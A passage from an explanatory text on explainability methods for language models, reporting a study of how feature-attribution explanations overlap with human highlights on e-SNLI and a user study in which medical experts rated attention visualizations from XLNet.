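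Basu and Chakraborty made a closer comparison on e-SNLI, where people had highlighted the decisive words. For GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral, they measured how much each explanation's top tokens overlapped with the human highlights, and correlated this overlap with the win rate. With several hundred examples per model, every correlation was between −0.02 and 0.04, so explanations that overlapped more with the human highlights were no more likely to pass the faithfulness test.

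### How experts judge attention displays

Attention maps can also lack plausibility. Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, asked five medical experts to each sort 200 research abstracts by type of study, such as systematic review or randomised trial. The experts saw the study type predicted by XLNet, another Transformer encoder, and the probability it assigned to that prediction. In most conditions they also saw the abstract's words marked according to last-layer attention, averaged over the heads. After each abstract, they rated from 1 to 5 how helpful the probability and the marked words had been.

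The probability received an average rating above 4, while the highlighted words were rated much lower. For systematic reviews, coloured backgrounds averaged 2.58 and bars under the words averaged 1.75, although people can generally read lengths more accurately than shades. Both displays showed the same kind of attention weights from the same model, so the difference reflects how the weights were drawn, not how faithful they were.

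Coloured backgrounds were also the least mentally demanding display, averaging 37 on a 100-point scale, compared with 46 for plain text. But the experts felt least frustrated and thought they performed best with no highlighting, perhaps because they were used to plain text. Carvallo and colleagues measured how helpful the highlights seemed, not whether they made the experts' decisions more accurate. With only five participants, one person's taste could also shift the averages considerably. There is some evidence that attention can help people work when trained for that purpose. Bastings and Filippova cite an experiment in which attention trained on human annotations helped people finish a task faster than ordinary or random attention did.
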